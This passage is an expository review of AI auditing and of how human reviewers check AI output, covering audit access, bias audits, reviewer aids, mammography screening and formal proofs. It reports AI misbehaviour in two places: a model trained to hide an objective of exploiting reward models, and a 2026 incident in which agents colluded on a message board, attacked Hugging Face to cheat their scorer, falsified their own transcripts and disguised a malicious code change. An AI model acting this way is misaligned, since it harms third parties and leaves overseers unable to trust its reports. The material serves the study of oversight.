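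The levels differ in what an auditor can conclude. At AAL-1, she might write that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The system might lack the ability, or she might not have found the right way to elicit it. At AAL-2, she could write that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

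More access also protects against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are correct for the part it examined but don't hold for the company as a whole. For example, auditors may test a product while the company's staff use an internal model with weaker safeguards.

The table describes what the paper's contributors expect auditors to find, based largely on experience in other industries. Nobody has yet compared audits at the four levels by planting problems and counting how many the auditors find.

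### Searching for a planted objective

An experiment at Anthropic came close to such a comparison. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not readily disclose. The objective was to give answers that the model expected reward models (programs that score an AI's answers during training) to rate highly, including answers that exploited flaws in the scoring and that users would not want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

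Three of the teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, analysing the model's internal workings and trying to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only question the model and read its replies, and did not find the objective. Auditors at AAL-1 mostly have this kind of access.

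The result supports the case for deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the chance of it being the team with the least access would still have been one in four. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. And since all four teams examined a model with a planted objective, the experiment doesn't show how often auditors would report such an objective in a model that had none.

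### Auditing what people understand

Comprehension audits, the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues, examine the people responsible for AI-assisted research. They would work as follows.

1. **Selection.** Outside auditors spend long enough at the company to learn how it works, then choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They choose some at random and others because the work is important or seems to have had little human attention.
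2. **Preparation.** They read the code, results and records of decisions, and draw up questions. The researchers don't yet know about the audit. The auditors may drop a case if they record why, unless they selected it at random.
3. **Meeting.** At short notice, the researchers explain the work for up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors want to know what they understood when they did the work, not what they have learned since.
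4. **Grading.** The work receives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. To pass, at least one researcher must be able to explain each important aspect. Nobody has to explain behaviour of AI models that the whole field doesn't yet understand.
5. **Response.** After a failure, the company must halt the release and use of anything that depends on the work until the researchers have closed the gap in their knowledge. They can appeal to a review board, but the halt stays in force meanwhile. A group that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and has to withdraw affected ones.

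These audits test whether people understand the work, not whether it is right. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension. In one of the proposal's invented examples, a team under deadline pressure takes a shortcut and passes because it can explain what it did and what it put off. A team that mistook pounds for kilograms, as in the earlier example of children's doses, might also explain every step fluently and pass. A team could also fail even if the AI had done the work perfectly.

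A pass therefore gives little direct evidence that an output is correct, but it does give evidence that somebody was in a position to judge it, which is more than a signature provides. To check the work itself as well, a company would need other auditors to repeat the experiments or test the code.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which two auditors would conduct 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, and failures would not halt anything. If 10% of the work deserved to fail, the pilot would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If the auditors recognised only half of the failures, their chance of identifying at least one would be 68%. At the pilot's pace of two audits a week, 182 audits would take the pair 91 weeks.

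The two auditors would grade separately at first, and the proposal counts 90% agreement as a success. Agreement would show that the grading rules are clear, but the same confident answer could fool both auditors. According to the paper, a pilot that found no gaps might mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audits can't detect when they don't. A company could find out which by asking a few teams to submit AI-written work they had deliberately not read, and checking whether the auditors failed them.

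### Bias audits in New York City

New York City has required one kind of AI audit since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine them for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor mainly has to calculate impact ratios. If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not as proof. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

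Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 of these audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. So the audits found disparities even with a narrow method.

The reassuring results are harder to trust, because in 83% of the audits the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose that, in the example above, 40 of 100 women advanced, and the tool also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, 40 of 120 women advanced and the ratio is 0.67. If the tool accepted them instead, 60 of 120 advanced and the ratio is 1.

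Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation makes the extreme assumption that the missing applicants all belong to a single group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

Yorke found that leaving out difficult cases can distort a test in the same way. When she kept only the parliamentary questions on which all eight configurations of the AI model agreed, the accuracy of her standard configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though its answers hadn't changed. Auditors who see only the second figure could easily overestimate the system, so they need to know which cases the company excluded.

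Some of the New York audits contained hardly any information about real hiring. When an employer has too little data of its own, the law allows auditors to use invented test data, and one auditor used scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor said tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

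Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) searched employers' websites and, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, found 14 audit reports among 267 employers. Employers decide whether their own software falls under the law, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer has broken it. But the researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, because publishing evidence of discrimination could invite lawsuits. If so, the published results make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

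The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post their audits.

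This record fits Power's description of audits as rituals, but it doesn't show that auditors can't find problems. The Comptroller's staff found many more than the department had. The bias auditors mostly did the calculation the law required, which they could do without establishing how a particular employer used the tool or who was missing from the data.

### An investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published their results in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

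OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat the program they believed would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

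A reviewer reading one agent's answer would have been unlikely to discover this. The investigators could discover it because they had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and could trace a message on the board to the agent that wrote it.

Their understanding improved as they got more time and more transcripts from OpenAI. They had planned one two-day visit but made three visits, totalling six days. On the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that had organised much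 of it.

The investigators also tested whether the evidence was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Auditors who depend on a company's data can often do a check like this, and it is much better than accepting the company's assurance.

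The records were incomplete, and the agents had also tampered with some of them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

The investigation had other important limits:

- OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, and a later intrusion into its own systems.
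- The investigators couldn't put questions to the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. The report states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to the conclusions is missing.
- The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis.

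Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data while drawing one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also failed to make clear that an agent under investigation had acted deceptively when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. The investigators corrected the mistakes they noticed but expect that others remain. Like the reviewers they audit, auditors of AI can therefore have more material than they can read and an unreliable assistant to summarise it.

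METR took no payment, but it accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 worth. It stands by its conclusions, but says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An unpaid investigator who needs an invitation has much the same reason to be lenient as Laux's auditors who hope to be rehired.

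METR had earlier called for broader investigations after such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says these would trace the behaviour to its origins in training, examine whether the company's planned fixes would work, and could take weeks or months. A commenter on the online version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

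The case shows that outsiders with good access can explain a complicated failure in a few days, but not that they would have discovered it, because everybody already knew about the attack when they arrived. The main model was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an audit that covered only released products would not have examined it.

### The record of financial audits

Financial auditing shows what might happen if AI audits became compulsory and routine. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have their accounts audited. A public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has inspected the auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

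The board's inspectors found that in 34% of the audits they examined in 2021, the auditors had not collected enough evidence to support their opinion on the company's accounts or its financial controls. The figure rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. An opinion with too little evidence behind it may also still be correct. But these auditors fell short despite having detailed standards, professional qualifications, a legal right to see the accounts and a regulator that can fine them. New auditors of AI companies would begin without most of this.

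Financial audits are also a poor way to discover deliberate deception. In 2024, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases of fraud within organisations and found that external auditors were the first to detect only 3% of them, while tips exposed 43%. Many of these frauds were probably too small to matter to the overall accounts, so 3% isn't a fair measure of how often auditors catch large ones. Still, it is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' expectation that audits at the two lower levels would find carelessness more readily than fraud. For the highest levels, they propose protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for employees who report what a company has hidden from its auditors.

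### What companies have to accept

The strongest promises of access to AI companies are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic called on governments to make this compulsory. Bodkin and colleagues think such evaluators could run comprehension audits, but neither company has promised to let them test what its staff understand.

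On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies can't be taken to court for breaking it.

Illinois has enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Bodkin and colleagues list among the rules leading AI companies to adopt more formal procedures. In California, a bill called AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Another California bill, SB 813, would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits.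 That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to prefer a lenient certifier.

Yorke found that official EU documents require AI providers to do substantial testing, but leave them important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. An auditor can confirm that a company met the threshold it chose, but she also needs the authority to say that the threshold was too low.

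## Whether aids and changed procedures make reviewers more accurate

Adding auditors, second readers or required signatures mostly leaves the checking as hard as before. If the third view is right, an organisation will gain more by changing the task so that reviewers have less to search or something definite to compare the output with. Several experiments have tested such changes, and the best of them measured what reviewers did both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

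### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may only look for reasons to accept it. If she writes down her own answer beforehand and the two differ, she knows that at least one is wrong. Researchers call requiring her to answer first a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a suggestion.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such features with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In one version, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in a third, they had to wait 30 seconds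 for it. In the comparison conditions, participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away or had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown straight away | Forcing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing features prevented almost half of the damage from wrong suggestions. They didn't raise overall accuracy, apparently because they also made participants more likely to reject correct suggestions. Judging from the averages, participants rejected about 33% of these with a forcing feature and 28% without one.

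But the participants were also better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. They rejected 52% of wrong suggestions with a forcing feature, compared with 36% when they saw the suggestion straight away. Rejecting extra suggestions at random until they had turned down 33% of the correct ones would have raised that 36% to only about 40%.

This is still weak evidence for answering first in particular. The three features did about equally well, so a short delay may work as well as a written answer. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants did best with no AI.

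Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing features failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared the estimates people made from pathology images on their own with those they gave after seeing an AI's estimate. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, so someone whose own estimate was 20% would end at about 30% if the AI's was 40%. They did this whether the advice made them more or less accurate, and they moved further under time pressure. People can also hold too firmly to their own opinion. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who had answered first usually kept a wrong answer even when the AI offered the right one.

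### Citations that a reviewer can look up

Another approach is to show the reviewer the evidence for each answer. American courts could use this for default judgments. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor without a trial, but it must first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages.

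In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4% of them, a defect should have prevented the judgment altogether. In 10%, the creditor should have received less money, and in 32%, the creditor should have had to amend its papers before judgment.

They then built an AI assistant that searches the file for each requirement, copies out the relevant passages, and discards any it can't find again in the original documents before writing a recommendation. The reviewer sees the recommendation beside the quoted passages and can open the page with the passage highlighted. She must still decide whether the passage proves that the requirement is met.

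The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave a randomly chosen group of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. Across 204 paired reviews, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

Worledge and colleagues also report how often students rejected defective and sound cases, which gives both of the rates that matter here.

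| What the defect should have led to | Defective cases | Catch rate without AI | Catch rate with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Amended papers | 44 | 86% | 89% | 31% | 18% |

For the first and last kinds of defect, the students caught slightly more and raised far fewer false alarms, which is an improvement at any level of caution. For the second, they caught about 17 defects instead of 11 and raised a few more false alarms. But there were few defects, and the whole improvement in the first row's catch rate comes from one case.

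The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations, because the other students had no AI. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, compared with 88% for unaided students and 94% for students using it. A court that followed every recommendation without reading the citations would have gained nearly as much accuracy. Isolating the effect of the citations would have required a third group that saw the same recommendations without them.

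Some other evidence suggests that pointing to the source matters. Students gained most on requirements that meant searching pages for a date, a balance or an address, where their errors fell by about half or more. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, whereas AI summaries improved neither time nor quality. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task, which is very close to what the third view predicts.

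Citations help much less when the AI reports that something is missing. If the assistant finds no sworn statement in the file, it has no passage to highlight, and the reviewer must search all 55 pages to be sure. Doctors have the same problem when their scanning software highlights nothing.

### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

If wrong advice does harm, perhaps the software should withhold it. In selective prediction, the software shows its answer when the answer is likely to help and otherwise tells the person to decide alone. Designers of these systems usually assume that a person who gets no advice will do as well as she would have if she had never had the software.

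Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. Each read nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, some saw every AI prediction, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions the researchers had chosen to withhold.

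The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers judged that the AI's prediction was likely to do harm.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions that needed treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments for conditions the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians who knew that the software had withheld a prediction left untreated 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, about as many as clinicians who saw the wrong prediction. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference in overall accuracy between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatment is unlikely to be.

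The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean that. Or the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, but they were also older and more likely to be doctors, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

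The experiment favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. As a result, about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. Real software has to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide more good ones. The result is also a reason for caution about the earlier routing calculation, which assumed that reviewers catch the same share of errors in the cases a router sends them. Knowing why they received a case may change how they judge it.

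### A screening trial in which AI chose the number of readers

The largest trial of a changed procedure is MASAI, in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious features.

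The trial's main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening round or within two years of her last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers in these women that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

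| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had a higher catch rate at the same false-alarm rate, with 44% less reading for the radiologists. The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. It is consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which met the trial's aim of ruling out a 20% increase.

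The rates imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. So most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding extra cancers at screening. Some of those would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer earlier often helps the patient, but the trial doesn't yet show how often it helped here.

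MASAI tested a whole workflow, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of a second reader. The AI selected which mammograms got two readers and also helped the radiologists read them, while the comparison group had two readers and no AI. The improvement could have come from the help with detection, radiologists taking more care over mammograms with high scores, or both. Measuring the second reader's effect would have required randomly assigning mammograms that scored 10 to one or two readers, with the same AI help for everyone.

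A Korean study, AI-STREAM, comes closer to isolating the effect of the aid, because only one radiologist reads each mammogram there. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI support raised the cancer detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in how many women the radiologists recalled. The review advises against using its combined figure for AI-STREAM, MASAI and a third trial, because the three addressed different questions.

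Like any method of routing cases, the scoring rule can also give too little review to cases that need more. In another set of mammograms, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had a single reader. Many were probably invisible at screening, so a second reader would have caught only some of them.

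### AI critics and debates

An AI critic reads another system's work and describes what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. The researchers counted the flaws people found, but a reviewer also has to decide whether each criticism is true and important.

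In the best-known experiment on debate with human judges, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while two AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotations, so the judges had some facts they could rely on.

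Experiments of this kind often compare debate with a single AI adviser that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. People who trust such an adviser do badly, so a method that makes them less trusting will appear to improve accuracy. In ordinary use, an AI system is right much more than half the time, and debate has to produce more accurate decisions than simply following the AI's recommendations.

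In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people recruited online four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered alone, then questioned an AI system for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. They knew that the system was usually but not always right. Its answer was correct for exactly three of each person's four questions.

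The participants were right 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing. After questioning the AI they were right 71% of the time, still below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting its answers. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the AI was wrong. Based on the overall figures, they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers.

Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They corrected significantly more of the AI's errors, but they also became less willing to follow the AI in general. Because it was right three times out of four, this led them to reject some correct answers. The arguments might still be worthwhile in an organisation where a missed error does far more harm than a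 false alarm.

Some participants caught errors by getting the AI to contradict itself, a useful technique for someone who doesn't know the subject. Others were lucky because the AI gave the right answer when they asked, as it did in 20 of the 72 cases. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people look for evidence online, and participants became more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong.

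The researchers also re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. They concluded that the teams succeeded partly because the people already knew some of the answers the AI got wrong. That advantage shrinks as AI systems learn more, so a good result with an older system may not hold for a newer one.

### Scientists' opinions of AI reviews

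AI criticisms of papers have become much better since 2022. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected the original peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, then had three AI systems review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence from the reviewer.

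| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on the combined measure, though its criticisms were wrong about twice as often. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for the AI reviewers, but it may also have kept out minor points that would have lowered their scores.

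The AI reviewers were particularly good at tedious work. They compared the authors' computer code with the text, which one of the scientists admitted not doing regularly because it takes so long. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct.

The AI reviewers were worst at knowing what is normal in a field. One complained that a particle physics paper hadn't published enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, although physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, don't usually publish that much. Another claimed that an air pollution study had failed to correct a known bias, but the paper described the correction in lines 489 to 496. An editor could settle the second complaint in a minute by reading those lines, but would need to know the field to dismiss the first.

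The study shows that AI can supply criticisms worth reading. It doesn't show that reading them improves an editor's decisions, because nobody used the reviews to make decisions, and without a complete list of each paper's flaws, nobody could calculate what share the reviews caught.

### Planting errors to test and train reviewers

Organisations can test any of these aids by planting errors for reviewers to find, and this may also make people better reviewers. A reviewer who misses an error in ordinary work usually never finds out, but if her organisation planted the error, it can tell her the same day. Airports have used this method for years. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and shows the screener soon afterwards whether she caught it.

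*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) sets out a procedure for testing how an AI system evaluates laboratory reports in science teaching. An instructor starts with a report that she has verified, then makes copies that each contain one mistake. She asks the system to evaluate each version in a fresh conversation. She then tells it, truthfully or not, that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally asks for a line-by-line check. Including the verified report shows whether the system also finds fault with correct work.

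Lavinda tried this on the free version of ChatGPT with a report on making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. ChatGPT found three of the five mistakes at first, and all five after the remark about the teaching assistant. One mistake it missed at first was a volume given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT accepted the figure, recalculated everything else to fit, and reported a plausible yield of 51%. It kept that yield even after spotting the wrong unit, though the correct yield was about 55%. It also raised some speculative doubts about the sound report.

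These results are only a demonstration, because each version was tried once and one person marked the answers. They concern the AI's ability to find errors, and Lavinda hasn't yet tested whether students who carry out the procedure get better at finding errors themselves. The results do suggest two habits for anyone who uses AI as a checker: asking it to look for errors instead of asking for its opinion, and redoing the calculation after it finds one.

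### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the most complete way of making AI's work checkable. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. A specialist who needed a week to check each one would take about 14 years to check them all. But many come with proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step.

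Lean checks proofs with a fairly small program called the kernel. The kernel applies fixed rules of logic, so being persuasive doesn't help a faulty argument pass. If the kernel accepts a proof and has no fault itself, the stated theorem follows from Lean's definitions and any assumptions the proof uses. Lean can list those assumptions, so a reviewer can quickly see whether the author has added an extra one. She doesn't need to follow the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

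The reviewer does need to know whether the formal theorem is the one the author meant to prove. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that for any number you choose, there is a larger prime $p$ such that $p+2$ is also prime. If the person writing this in Lean leaves out the condition that $p$ is larger than the chosen number, the statement only requires one such pair to exist. Lean's kernel will then correctly accept a very short proof that uses 3 and 5.

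Definitions can cause subtler problems. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, which is convenient for programmers but can make a carelessly written statement true for an irrelevant reason. Statements in advanced mathematics may also depend on long chains of definitions, so checking them takes expertise. Even then, checking a statement is usually far less work than checking its proof, and several mathematicians can compare their readings of the same few lines.

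It helps if a person writes the formal statement before the AI starts work, because an AI that writes both the statement and the proof may misunderstand the problem in the same way twice. The experts who approved the tests in SWE-bench had a similar difficulty, since they had to notice when the tests' requirements differed from the description's.

People must also decide whether a result is new, whether it matters, and whether the manuscript claims more than the formal theorem proves. The kernel cannot check manuscripts that have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that those results could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

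### Whether AI can be trusted to check AI

Most of these aids rely on AI. An obvious objection is that organisations need help because people can't judge an AI's work reliably, and people can't reliably judge the help of a second AI system either, so they will inherit its errors. A reviewer who approves a report because an AI critic found nothing wrong is trusting the critic instead of the system that wrote the report.

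Using a different company's system as the critic doesn't fully solve this. The three AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues came from three companies. The researchers paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of the pairs from two AI systems, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. AI reviews were about half as long as human ones, so a single match makes up a larger share of the pairs, but that explains only about a factor of two in this sevenfold difference. AI reviewers that overlap this much probably also miss many of the same problems.

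One reply is that a reviewer doesn't have to trust a critic whose claims she can check. If the critic points her to a line of code or a page in a court file, she can look for herself, and a false criticism only wastes her time. This is the reasoning behind debate, and it works well for false alarms but not for errors the critic fails to mention, because it hasn't pointed her to anything she can check.

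The effect of those omissions depends on what the reviewer does when the critic raises no objection. Suppose she catches 22 of 50 errors (44%) alone and recognises 90% of the errors that a critic points out. The table shows how many she would catch with a good critic and with one that shares many of the first system's blind spots.

| Errors the critic points out | She also searches the rest as carefully as before | She checks only what the critic points out |
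|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 36 | 27 |
| 15 of 50 | 29 | 14 |

If the critic is poor, a reviewer who relies on it and stops searching does worse than she would without it. The results from Skitka's students and Jabbour's clinicians suggest that people tend to relax, or draw the wrong conclusion, when software gives them no warning. An organisation could guard against this by having the reviewer record her own findings before seeing the critic's.

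A second reply is that some checks don't depend on an AI system's judgement. A program that confirms a quotation appears in its source, a test that runs a piece of code, and Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, all follow fixed rules. AI can find the proof or passage, and the check will reject an invalid proof or a passage that isn't in the source. This largely answers the objection for whatever the check covers, but people still have to decide whether it covers the right thing.

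For everything else, an organisation can plant errors to test the reviewer and her AI critic together, without having to trust either AI system. Some of the planted errors should be ones that earlier systems made, since those are more likely to expose blind spots that the two systems share. The test still can't include kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.
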